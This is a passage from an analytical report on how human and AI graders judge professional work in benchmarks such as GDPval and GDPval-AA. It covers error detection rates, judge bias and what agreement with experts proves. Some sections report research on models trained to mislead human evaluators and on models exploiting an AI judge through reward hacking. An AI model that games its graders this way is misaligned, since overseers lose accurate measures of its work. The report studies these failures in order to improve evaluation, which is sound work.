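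Researchers have since run similar tests on AI work. *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (epocrates, 2025) summarizes an experiment in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 draft replies to patients. Four drafts contained a false statement or a potentially harmful omission.

| Reviewers | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Students inspecting a spreadsheet alone (Panko) | 63% |
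| The same students in groups of three (Panko) | 83% |
| *BMJ* reviewers in 1998 (Godlee and colleagues) | about 25% |
| *BMJ* reviewers in 2008, major errors (Schroter and colleagues) | 29% to 33% |
| Doctors checking draft messages (epocrates) | 25% to 35%, depending on the error |

The students' 63% is typical for spreadsheets. Panko's 2016 review covers nine experiments with over 1,000 participants and gives an average detection rate of 60%, but the rate varies widely between errors. In one of the experiments, Anderson had experienced developers look for 14 errors. Three of the errors were each found by fewer than 10% of the developers, half were each found by fewer than 40%, and nobody found all 14. Experience doesn't seem to help much. In a 1993 study by Galletta and colleagues, experienced spreadsheet users worked faster than inexperienced ones but found no more errors.

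If each student had a 63% chance of finding any given error, independently of the others, three students together would have found 95% of the errors. They found 83%, because students often missed the same errors. Group discussions never turned up a new error, and one group lost an error that a member had already found. The three graders of each GDPval deliverable may similarly have missed the same difficult errors.

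In the *BMJ* studies, reviewers' verdicts depended on what they noticed. The error that Schroter's reviewers found most often was biased randomization, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection had spotted it, compared with under 40% of those who did not recommend rejection. Some reviewers may have stopped listing faults once they had enough to reject a paper, so the detection rates may slightly understate what they noticed. The number of major errors found also varied widely between reviewers, with a mean of 2.58 and a standard deviation of 1.9 on the first paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. Hiding the authors' identities made no difference to how many weaknesses Godlee's reviewers found, so blinding can't be expected to fix the problem of missed errors in GDPval.

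The doctors checking draft messages reviewed much shorter documents than GDPval's graders did, but they missed most of the errors. Between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Even so, 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

Other medical studies are more encouraging. In the emergency department study, an audit of 50 AI drafts found one invented detail, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six physicians removed it, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. *For the record*, a review of tools that draft clinical notes, cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people reviewed notes made with speech recognition. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists reported significant invented content in 6.5% of the AI's responses and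 usually identified it when they oversaw the AI. That figure includes only what cardiologists noticed, so it may be too low. People probably catch errors best when they know the case or can quickly check what happened, whereas GDPval's graders know the occupation but not the client.

Nobody has published an error detection rate for GDPval's graders. They had more time than most of these reviewers and could compare two deliverables, but they were choosing the better one rather than looking for errors. A reasonable guess is that they caught between 30% and 60% of errors, with a rate for omissions near the bottom of that range or below it.

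### Does training make AI errors harder to spot?

AI companies train models partly on human approval, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If people approve of convincing mistakes, a model could learn to make its mistakes more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave 35 freelancers three minutes to judge an AI's answer about a long text, and gave 10 students ten minutes to judge a program.

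After the training, the models were barely more accurate, but people accepted more of their wrong answers. On the reading questions, the share accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one form of training and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. For wrong programs, it rose by 18.3 percentage points. Some of those programs passed every simple test the students wrote but failed more demanding ones.

Later work has weakened this evidence considerably. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the study's code cut the texts so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model, which scored the answers during training, was never given the text, so the model being trained could learn only to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems for one form of the training and switched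 to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the model no longer gained reward by being wrong. They didn't repeat the human evaluation, and they still think the general risk is plausible.

Their criticism doesn't affect Wen's figures from before the training, when people under time pressure already accepted more than 40% of wrong answers to the reading questions. Whether ordinary training makes this worse is still unsettled. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that errors in AI-generated research will be especially hard to spot, because training rewards work that looks correct to people and because AI errors differ from the human errors reviewers are used to. If so, graders would miss a larger share of the AI's errors than of the human's, and win rates would favor the AI even when both made errors equally often.

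### What GDPval's graders gave as reasons

OpenAI sorted the graders' written reasons for their verdicts on four models into seven types. The table combines some of these types and shows them as percentages of each model's verdicts.

| Reason | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual errors | 2.7% | 3.4% | 2.2% | 3.2% |
| Missing files, content or visuals | 8.0% | 19.2% | 9.2% | 17.7% |
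| Wrong format or unusable files | 1.5% | 5.6% | 1.6% | 5.8% |
| Broken formatting | 2.6% | 4.6% | 5.1% | 8.2% |
| Any of these | 14.7% | 32.9% | 18.1% | 34.8% |

The published percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 1,980 verdicts, so GPT-5's 2.2% is 44 verdicts. The paper concludes from these low counts that factual errors are relatively rare.

But most of the losses have no label. Claude lost 52.4% of its comparisons outright, and only 14.7% of verdicts have a label, so the table leaves more than 70% of its losses unexplained. According to a footnote in Patwardhan and colleagues' preprint, each sample could have only one label and got none if the grader's reason was unclear. If a grader complained of both a missing chart and a wrong total, at most one of those complaints counted. The labelling may also have changed between versions of the paper. In the preprint, GPT-5 and Grok had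 the fewest accuracy errors, but in the later table GPT-5 and Claude have the fewest.

Factual errors may really have been rare in these deliverables, but tests that check facts one by one give some reason to doubt it. Claude Fable 5, a much newer model, passed every check on only 3% of AA-Briefcase's tasks, and the best model on MKA failed more than a quarter of the weighted criteria. But those tasks differ from GDPval's, and some failures were omissions rather than false statements.

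Graders may instead have missed most of the errors. If they caught between 30% and 60%, Claude's 2.7% would correspond to a real rate of about 4% to 9%. If factual errors also explain 18% of Claude's unlabeled losses, the same share as of its labeled ones, noticed errors would have decided about 9.5% of all its comparisons, and the real error rate would be 16% to 32%. By these rough calculations, the table is compatible with an error rate of 3% and also with the 30% in the worked example.

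Graders may also have noticed errors but not considered them decisive, since their job includes weighing errors against strengths. If the work won anyway, those errors wouldn't appear in a list of reasons for losing. When other experts re-rated GPT-5's losses, they called only about 3% of them catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, but they could only consider errors they saw.

Graders probably missed some errors and forgave others. The table can't establish that errors were rare. OpenAI could investigate by having specialists check every figure and source in 50 winning AI deliverables, then asking the graders about any serious error their comments didn't mention.

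### Ways to catch more errors

More time alone may not help much. Panko took steps to keep students from rushing their inspection, but they still missed 37% of the errors. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) combined trials in which peer reviewers spent just under two hours on a paper, with or without training. GDPval's graders spend about as long on a task. Training didn't improve the peer reviewers' reports. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, concludes that training may slightly improve error detection. It also concludes that emails reminding reviewers to check reporting checklists probably make little or no difference to how complete the reporting is.

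Extra time would be more useful if graders had to spend it tracing figures and citations to their sources. One checker could do this once for each deliverable and give all three graders the results. At GDPval's median wages of about $47 an hour, spending an hour on each of one model's 660 outputs and the 220 human deliverables would cost about $42,000, or roughly a quarter of what the grading costs. The checker would have to check the AI and human work equally, because checking only the AI's work would create a bias in the other direction. Tracing would catch invented citations and miscopied numbers, but not an exception missing from both memos.

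Specialists can look for errors that a general reviewer overlooks. *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues, 2007) found in a randomized trial that adding a statistical reviewer improved papers. In GDPval, one person could check the formulas in a workbook while another judged whether the sample made sense. They could combine their lists of errors without meeting, since Panko's groups gained nothing else from meeting.

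AI reviewers have become a serious option for finding errors. In *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010), two error-checking programs did very poorly compared with people. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71 of them, for about 30 cents a paper, and the worst found 30. Running the same model again didn't turn up more errors, but combining all the systems raised the total to 93. The seven errors they all missed were omissions. For example, Litvak deleted one paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system flagged that it was missing.

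The best system made 512 comments to find its 71 errors. Many of the other comments may also have been right, since the original papers had flaws of their own, but Litvak didn't check them. In *To Err Is Human*, people checked the AI's findings and confirmed 83.2% of them, though the AI found only 60% of the planted errors. False alarms matter because people tend to trust them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists received suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. If an AI reviewer helps GDPval's graders, it should examine both deliverables, and the graders should confirm each error before counting it.

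Planted errors can show whether the checks added to a benchmark work. OpenAI could put a known mistake into some deliverables and give them to graders who don't know which ones contain it. The mistakes should range from wrong formulas to missing exceptions, and should appear in both AI and human work so that OpenAI can compare how often graders catch them in each. They should also be hard to find, since Litvak's first set was so obvious that the models found nearly all of it. Other graders should receive each altered deliverable in its original form, so that OpenAI can measure how much the mistake changes the win rate.

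Grading 200 such comparisons would cost about $17,000. If graders noticed half of the planted errors, the 95% margin of error would be about 7 percentage points, assuming independent verdicts. In the first worked example, graders noticed a serious error in 15% of the AI's deliverables, and the AI won 51% of the time. With a detection rate between 43% and 57%, between 26% and 35% of the deliverables would actually contain a serious error, and the AI would win between 39% and 44% of the time if graders noticed them all. These estimates hold only if the planted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones.

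## Automated graders and their agreement with experts

Grading one model's work on GDPval takes close to 2,000 hours of professional time, so it is hard to repeat for every new release. A cheaper option is an *automated grader*, an AI model that judges the work in place of a human.

### How GDPval's automated grader works

Patwardhan and colleagues based their grader on GPT-5, set to high reasoning effort. For each comparison, it receives the request, the reference files, the two deliverables and a rubric. It can open the files with Python tools before it picks the better deliverable.

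An expert trained in rubric writing drafted each rubric, and another expert from the task's occupation reviewed it. OpenAI then used a model to suggest improvements, and an expert rubric writer checked every revision. The paper doesn't mention giving these rubrics to the human graders, so the automated grader may have used a checklist that the experts it was imitating never saw.

OpenAI marks 12 of the 220 public tasks as ungradable. The grader has no internet access, so it can't grade tasks that need the internet, such as finding and downloading music. It can run only Python, which rules out three of the five public tasks for software developers.

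On the remaining tasks, the automated grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time by the same measure. Guessing would produce about 51% agreement for models near parity, about 20 points below the experts' rate and about 15 below the grader's.

The grader's agreement with experts came closest to the experts' agreement with each other on work by models from companies other than OpenAI. It agreed with experts less on work by capable OpenAI models, which Patwardhan and colleagues connect to evidence that AI models often favor their own responses. But low agreement doesn't show which side a grader favors, since a grader that was too harsh on OpenAI's work would also agree less with experts.

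An outside test hints that OpenAI's automated grader favors AI work more than experts do. The developers of Inspect Evals, a collection of AI tests, ran GPT-5 with low reasoning effort and submitted its work to the grader. Their *GDPval* documentation reports that the grader judged everything three times and gave an average score of 47.3%, with a margin of 6.2 points. OpenAI's leaderboard listed the same model at 31.9% for wins alone and 34.6% with ties.

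If experts produced the leaderboard figure, random grading mistakes are unlikely to explain the gap. Such mistakes pull scores towards 50%, but the automated grader would have had to reverse about 41% of the experts' verdicts to turn 34.6% into 47.3%. A grader bias in favour of GPT-5's work could explain the gap more easily. GPT-5's work could also have been better, because the Inspect developers gave it different tools from the ones OpenAI had used. Experts could settle the question by grading the same submission as the automated grader.

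### From one Gemini judge to a panel of three

Artificial Analysis, which runs AA-Briefcase, also runs GDPval-AA, its own version of GDPval in which AI models judge other models' work on the 220 public tasks. Artificial Analysis converts the verdicts into Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning a comparison.

Artificial Analysis at first used a single automated judge. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes Gemini 3 Pro grading each pair of outputs as a win, loss or tie. Notes on an interview with the company's founders, titled *Artificial Analysis*, describe this judge as extensively tested. Even so, the judge was a Google model, and its verdicts determined how Google's competitors ranked.

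In June 2026, Artificial Analysis introduced a second version that used a rotating panel of judges, raised the limit from 100 to 250 turns per task, and set human performance at 1000 on the rating scale. In September, Artificial Analysis changed how it chose comparisons and fixed the scale to a new reference point.

The current version, 2.1, has three judges: GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. According to Artificial Analysis, one of them judges each comparison. The judge receives the task, the reference files and two submissions randomly labeled A and B, and decides which one responds better to it. Early comparisons pair each model with a wide range of opponents. Later ones mostly pair models with similar ratings, because those results are harder to predict and so more informative.

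Rotating the judges spreads their biases out without removing them. Suppose each judge raises the win rate of its own company's models by 10 percentage points. A model that would otherwise win 50% of the time would gain about 70 Elo points if its own company's model were the only judge. With three judges taking turns, the average gain would be 3.3 percentage points, or about 23 Elo points.

That could still decide which model ranks first. On Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* leaderboard, Claude Opus 5.5 has 1866 points, Meta's Muse Wonder Full has 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro has 1856. Of the three developers, only Anthropic has a model on the panel. The margins of error are 25 to 27 points, so the order is uncertain even if the judging is unbiased. Claude Opus 5 is on the leaderboard too, in 15th place, and the published method mentions no rule against it judging its own work.

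Artificial Analysis uses a panel differently in Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work. All three judges grade every rubric criterion, and the company averages their verdicts. This costs more, but it prevents one judge's error from deciding the result. The company checked this panel for bias towards the judges' own model families and found it "minimal", though it gives no figure.

*The AI Productivity Index* (2025), by contrast, describes a rubric-based test from the company Mercor that replaced its panel of judges with Gemini 2.5 Pro alone and increased the number of runs per task for each tested model from three to eight. The extra runs average out more of the random variation in a model's attempts, but they don't correct for Gemini's preferences.

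### How ratings between models differ from wins against people

If two models have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the Elo scale implies that A beats B with probability

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model in different units. Only the difference between ratings matters, so adding 500 points to every model's rating would not change the predicted win rates. Someone therefore has to fix one rating as the anchor.

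On a scale that sets human performance at 1000, GPT-5.5's June rating of 1531 implied that it would beat professionals about 96% of the time. On GDPval, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 beat or tied professionals 84.9% of the time, which corresponds to a rating of about 1300. The two tests used different judges and tools, so their results needn't match. Ratings far from 1000 also depend on chains of comparisons. If model A usually beats model B, and B usually beats a professional, the rating formula predicts that A will beat the professional even more often than B does.

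That prediction can fail when AI models share a weakness. Suppose two models both calculate the audit's quarterly changes backwards. When a judge compares their workbooks, the mistake gives neither an advantage, so the tidier workbook wins. Both should lose to a professional who noticed the reversed columns. A model could climb the leaderboard by improving its layout while still making this mistake every time.

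Version 2.1 no longer uses a human anchor and instead sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. Claude Opus 5.5's score of 1866 means that it should beat that model about 82% of the time. This score can't be compared with the 1000 assigned to professionals, which belonged to an older scale.

The new version also allows for unreliable judges, using a method called Crowd-BT. In its standard form, a judge of quality $\eta$ prefers A with probability

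$$\eta P + (1-\eta)(1-P)$$

where $P$ is the chance that A would beat B with a perfect judge. This is the earlier formula for random grading errors, with $\eta$ in place of $1-e$. If $\eta$ is 0.9 and A wins 74% of comparisons, the model infers that A deserved 80%, which widens its lead from about 180 Elo points to 240.

Artificial Analysis estimates judge quality from past GDPval-AA verdicts. These verdicts can show that a judge is inconsistent or often disagrees with the others, but they can't show that all three judges prefer the wrong workbook. Detecting that would require comparing the judges' verdicts with experts', and the published method for GDPval-AA doesn't include a rate of agreement with experts.

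### Three judges and 32 expert verdicts

Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) compared their automated judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with experts on a small scale. *Joules-to-GDP* estimated how much economic value AI produces per unit of energy on GDPval's public tasks. An AI deliverable counted as valuable if the judge rated it as good as or better than a professional's, so the results depended heavily on the judge.

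To test how much the choice of judge mattered, two other models judged the same work from GLM 5.2, an AI model made by the Chinese company Z.ai.

| Judges | Same verdict (win, tie or loss) | Same answer on win-or-tie versus loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.2% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 mini | 74.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini | 72.3% | 72.8% |

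The last column implies that all three judges gave the same answer in about 64% of comparisons. Gemini alone disagreed in about 9%, Claude alone in 12% and GPT-5 mini alone in 15%. Using a majority vote instead of Gemini's verdicts would therefore have changed about 9% of the results.

Gemini also judged two separate GLM 5.2 attempts at each of the 220 tasks and gave both attempts the same verdict on 171 tasks (77.7%). So replacing the judge changed the verdict about as often as having GLM 5.2 redo the task.

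Then experts reviewed 32 randomly chosen comparisons without knowing which deliverable was the AI's. They agreed with Gemini on 23, or 71.9%. For a sample this small, a common choice is the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat{p} = 23/32$, $n = 32$ and $z = 1.96$, the 95% interval runs from about 55% to 84%. Gemini might match an expert only slightly more often than a coin toss would, or more often than GDPval's experts matched each other. Zeinali and colleagues mention a published figure of 64.7% for agreement between people on related judgments, which is also well inside the interval.

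Narrowing the margin to 5 points either way would take about 310 comparisons. That would cost about $27,000 at GDPval's average grading cost of $86 per comparison. Artificial Analysis could run a similar check on GDPval-AA, preferably with enough comparisons per judge to show whether one is much worse than the others.

### Does a more elaborate grader work better?

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) tested five ways to set up a grader that scores one piece of work at a time in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organization RAND. The simplest put the whole rubric into a single prompt. The other four had an AI rewrite the rubric, checked listed items one by one, split the rubric into weighted subcriteria, or used software to tune the prompt on synthetic examples.

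Experts had already scored all the material, which included student essays, answers to biology questions, records of AI agents ordering DNA, and AI responses to harmful requests. Dev and colleagues measured each grader's error as the average distance between its scores and the expert scores, adjusted for the length of the scale.

The single prompt usually had the lowest error. Checking items one by one may have helped smaller models grade the biology answers, though the difference could be chance. AI-rewritten rubrics made every model worse than a much older grader at grading the responses to harmful requests. OpenAI also had an AI refine GDPval's rubrics, so having experts check each revision was probably wise.

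In RAND's main result, the single-prompt method reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline graders. Those baselines also used the single-rubric prompts, but with older or smaller models, so the reduction is evidence for using a stronger model. The evidence for keeping the prompt simple comes from comparing the five methods on the same model, where the differences were often smaller.

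Dev and colleagues also compared their best grader, GPT-4.1 with a single prompt, with a few non-experts. Three administrative assistants had an average error of 16% on the essays, and GPT-4.1's was 3 points lower. Three research assistants had an error of 14% on the biology answers, and GPT-4.1's was 1.5 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4.1 cost less than a thousandth as much as the human graders. These results are good evidence for using AI instead of untrained graders, but much weaker evidence about whether it could replace a senior auditor who is choosing between two workbooks.

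OpenAI's HealthBench applies the single-rubric approach to medicine on a large scale. Physicians wrote rubrics for 5,000 health conversations, and in Artificial Analysis' version, GPT-4.1 grades each reply against them. Because the physicians have already decided what a good reply should contain, such as when to send someone to the emergency room, GPT-4.1 mainly has to check whether the reply contains it, as with the factual criteria in MKA. A doctor comparing two replies would also have to decide what mattered most.

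### Position, length and family

Researchers have found that the order of the answers, their length, and whether a related model wrote them can affect an AI judge's decision. Each of these biases needs a different remedy.

*Position bias* is the easiest bias to handle. Researchers can show the judge each pair twice, reversing the order the second time. If the judge picks whichever workbook came first both times, its verdict depended on the order, and they can record a tie. Zeinali and colleagues instead had each side appear first equally often, and GDPval-AA assigns positions at random.

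Those methods prevent position bias from systematically favoring one side, but it still adds some random error. Suppose a judge picks the first workbook in 20% of pairs regardless of quality and judges the rest correctly. With random positions, an AI that should win 80% of comparisons would win 74%. Crowd-BT could correct for this if it estimated the judge's quality at 0.9.

*Length bias* is harder to correct because, as with the lease memos, adjusting for length can remove an advantage that the longer answer deserves. Rubrics can add to the bias, since a reply that mentions everything has more chances to earn points. Artificial Analysis adjusts HealthBench scores for length.

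Bias towards a judge's own model family is the hardest to measure, because a high score for a related model might be deserved. It helps to compare the judge with experts separately for each model family, as OpenAI did. The "minimal" bias found in Harvey LAB-AA is encouraging, but the judges were newer and applied narrow pass-or-fail criteria. A judge asked only which of two memos is better can more easily favor a familiar style.

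AI judges may also favor AI-assisted work in general, which a panel of AI models wouldn't fix. Zeinali and colleagues found that GLM 5.2's deliverables won or tied about half as often against work by professionals who had used Claude as against work by professionals who hadn't used AI. They conclude that assisted work sets a higher standard, and they may well be right. But Gemini made these judgments, so some of the difference could come from a bias toward AI writing or layout. Experts could check this by judging GLM 5.2's deliverables against both kinds of professional work.

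### What the grader sees when it opens a file

A human grader opens a slide deck in PowerPoint, much as the client would. Automated graders often work from a converted copy, which can hide faults in the original or introduce new ones.

OpenAI's grader replaces Arial with Liberation Sans, which has the same letter widths, so lines should break in the same places. But it lacks suitable substitutes for some fonts in the human deliverables, so those files display differently than they would with the right fonts. For example, a title that fits on the professional's screen could run into the chart below it when the grader converts the file. OpenAI's own models worked with the same preinstalled software as the grader, so their files were less likely to have this problem, and conversion errors may therefore favor the AI.

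An image of a spreadsheet shows the number in a cell but not the formula behind it, so a total that leaves out the last row looks normal. GDPval-AA gives its judges documents as both text and images, but the text can expose this error only if the conversion keeps the formulas and the judge checks them. The images show layout problems that text alone would miss, such as overlapping text boxes on a slide.

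Length also limits what an automated judge can see. Zeinali and colleagues gave their judge the full text of each deliverable but capped the page images at 48. In a 60-page report, the judge could read the text of the last 12 pages but could not see a badly drawn chart on them. Their system also inspected code without running it, so the judge could miss a program that crashes when the client runs it.

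Audio and video files limit which models can serve as judges. GDPval-AA sends every comparison involving these files to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the other two judges can't offset its preferences on those tasks. OpenAI's grader can transcribe some speech but processes other sounds poorly, which is a serious weakness when judging an audio technician's work.

Even when a file is converted perfectly, the judge can misread it. GDP.pdf, a test by Surge AI, measures how well models answer questions about long professional documents containing text, tables and charts. When Artificial Analysis added it to its index in September 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, now one of GDPval-AA's judges, met every criterion on 28.2% of attempts. Tasks average about 13 criteria, so a model that met each one independently about 91% of the time would get a similar score. A judge that misreads even one detail in eleven could easily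 overlook a wrong figure in a report or mark down a correct one.

Some graders also can't check claims against their sources. In AA-Briefcase, the judge applying the rubric sees the deliverable but not the files it cites, and is instructed to check that citations are "present, specific, and well-formed", so a convincing invented citation could pass. Harvey LAB-AA does better because one AI model lists possible false statements and another checks each against the case documents. But this check excludes citations to case law and statutes, so it wouldn't catch an invented court judgment.

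## What agreement with experts proves about an automated grader

OpenAI's automated grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues describe the grader as "only 5% below" the human figure. That small gap doesn't necessarily mean that the grader is almost as good as an expert or can replace one. Patwardhan and colleagues don't claim that it does, and they still recommend expert grading, but other researchers have used the same comparison to defend automated graders.

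The argument depends on the assumptions that no grader could agree with experts more often than experts agree with each other, that agreeing with experts means being right, and that the agreement rate will hold for models and uses nobody has checked.

### Human agreement isn't the ceiling

*Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) hypothesizes that agreement between people is roughly the upper limit on how well a program can label tweets. By that standard, OpenAI's grader has almost no room to improve.

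When two experts disagree, either could be wrong. A perfect grader would disagree with an expert only when the expert was wrong, so it would agree with experts more often than they agree with each other.

Under the earlier error model, GDPval's experts are right about 82% of the time. A perfect grader would therefore agree with an expert about 82% of the time, which is the real ceiling on agreement.

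Let $q$ be an expert's accuracy and $a$ the automated grader's. Leaving ties aside and assuming independent errors, the two agree at rate

$$A = qa + (1-q)(1-a)$$

With $A$ at 65.7%, solving for the grader's accuracy gives

$$a = \frac{A - (1-q)}{2q - 1} = \frac{0.657 - 0.178}{0.645} \approx 0.74$$

The five-point gap in agreement therefore corresponds to an eight-point gap in accuracy. The grader is wrong about 26% of the time and an expert about 18%, so the grader makes almost 1.5 times as many mistakes.

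A majority vote of GDPval's three experts does better still, at about 92%. If the automated grader repeated its mistakes, running it three times would help much less, so even a grader as accurate as one expert couldn't replace the panel.

Ratings of second-language speech show the same gap between how much human raters agree with each other and the most a program could agree with them. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 trained raters scored 140 speech samples. Two raters' scores typically correlated at only 0.39, but one rater's scores correlated at about 0.6 with the average of all 80. A program that reproduced that average would therefore agree with individual raters much more than they agree with each other.

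Comparing a grader with the average or majority of several people's judgments can also make it look better than a person. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) reports that an AI judge's chance-corrected agreement with the majority of four people was 0.73, higher than the agreement between any two of them. This comparison favors the judge because a majority is less noisy than one person. The judge's agreement with each person separately was 0.53 to 0.58, and the people's agreement with each other averaged 0.53. That is still good evidence that the judge agreed with these people as much as a fifth person would have.

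### When experts and the grader make the same mistakes

The 82% and 74% estimates assume that errors are independent. The agreement rates would still be 70.8% and 65.7% if nobody checked the substance, experts chose the more polished deliverable 82% of the time, and the automated grader chose it 74% of the time. The table shows how four possible graders would do if the more polished deliverable were better in 80% of pairs.

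| Grader | Picks the better deliverable | Agrees with an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Another expert | 69% | 71% |
| The automated grader | 65% | 66% |
| One that always picks the more polished deliverable | 80% | 82% |
| One that always picks the better deliverable | 100% | 69% |

The perfect grader now agrees with experts less often than experts agree with each other. A developer who picked the grader with the highest expert agreement would get the one that scores only polish.

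GDPval's experts surely check some of the substance, so this is an extreme case. But experts reward padding, as the experiment with conference reviews showed, and AI judges often favor length too. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that, on one set of machine-written summaries, removing a judge's preference for length made its ranking match human scores less well, because people had also given longer summaries higher scores. The correction made the judge worse if the extra length was useful, but improved it if the extra length was padding, even though its agreement with people fell.

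AI judges also share errors with one another, so a panel of them provides less evidence than the same number of independent judges would. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers with known winners. The judges were 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. When one judge was wrong, a second was also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors had been independent. By the formula used earlier for repeated verdicts, the three judges provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones. Two of the three are also on GDPval-AA's panel.

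Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the reference answers, which would make all the judges look wrong at once. Hossain and colleagues found that wrong references had little effect on ten less accurate judges, but wrong references would matter more for judges that make few real errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) similarly reports that two different kinds of automated judge made the same confident errors and agreed with each other more than with human labels.

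### How equal agreement can reverse a ranking

An agreement rate also doesn't show which side the disagreements favor. Suppose experts and an automated grader each compare 100 deliverables from model A and 100 from model B with human work. The grader disagrees with the experts on 34 comparisons for each model, about the same rate as on GDPval.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| AI wins according to experts | 45 | 50 |
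| Losses that the grader turns into wins | 20 | 14 |
| Wins that the grader turns into losses | 14 | 20 |
| Agreement with experts | 66% | 66% |
| AI wins according to the grader | 51 | 44 |

Experts put B ahead by five points, but the grader puts A ahead by seven. The disagreements don't have to be very lopsided to cause this reversal, because a model's win rate would rise by 34 points if all 34 disagreements favored it.

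The example verdicts in an AI judge's prompt can produce a similar distortion. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), researchers changed only these examples and kept a model's answers to questions about videos the same. When most of the examples were acceptances, the model's measured accuracy rose by 26.8 points, but the judge's agreement with people did not improve.

An automated grader's errors can favor one model even when nobody has skewed the prompt. In Fiedler's study of exam questions, two models were within 0.3 points of each other in mathematics when graded against the answer key, but Mistral Large, acting as judge, scored one of them 4.6 points higher. In biology, a second judge also had difficulty with Gemma's answers, so switching to that judge wouldn't have solved the problem.

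Similar totals don't prove that two graders agree on individual cases. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) compared a rulebook with a panel of AI judges in a simulated policy exercise. The panel changed 40 of 378 outcomes, but the number of successes changed by only 8, because 24 changes went one way and 16 the other.

### Why validation on weak models may not carry over

High agreement with experts on a weak model's work proves little about a grader, as GPT-4o's results showed. As models improve, their remaining errors also become harder to find, so the grader's task is no longer the one researchers tested it on.

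An automated grader can also err in different directions for different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when AI judges marked other models' answers against their own, they overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own mistakes. They also underrated more accurate models because they rejected correct answers to questions they had got wrong.

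In the audit task, a grader that missed the reversed columns might approve a weak model's workbook with the quarterly changes calculated backwards and mark down a stronger model that noticed the reversal. OpenAI validated its grader on models no newer than GPT-5, so the grader's agreement with experts on GPT-5.5's work could be quite different.

A grader can also fit its validation sample too closely. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge whose developers adjusted its prompt until it matched 80% of the reference labels for 15 software projects. On the full set of 54 projects, it matched 51.9%.

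### What happens when developers optimize against the grader

Developers also use automated graders to improve their models. They can have a model write several versions of a deliverable and keep the one with the highest grade, or train the model to earn higher grades. Both methods favor outputs with high grades, including those the grader scored too high by mistake.

Suppose a model writes four versions of a workbook, and half of the variation in their grades comes from real differences in quality and half from grading error. On average, the highest of the four grades is about one standard deviation above the mean, but only half of that gain reflects better work. When GPT-5 picked the best of its own four attempts for GDPval, experts judged the chosen version, so its mistakes in choosing couldn't directly inflate the win rate.

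Training a model against an automated grader can lead it to answers that the grader scores too highly. In one experiment in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a small AI judge that was given the correct answers scored another model's solutions to school math problems during training. The judge's scores rose sharply, but the model's accuracy on test problems peaked early.

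A more accurate judge can be easier to exploit. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) compared two math judges, one 97.9% accurate and the other 93.3%. The more accurate judge accepted certain nearly empty answers on over 60% of problems. When trained on hard problems, models learned to exploit it in all three runs, compared with one of three for the other judge. Lyu and colleagues had first taught these models to give such answers occasionally, and models without that preparation never exploited a judge. The experiment therefore shows what can happen once a model finds a flaw, but it doesn't measure how often models find one.

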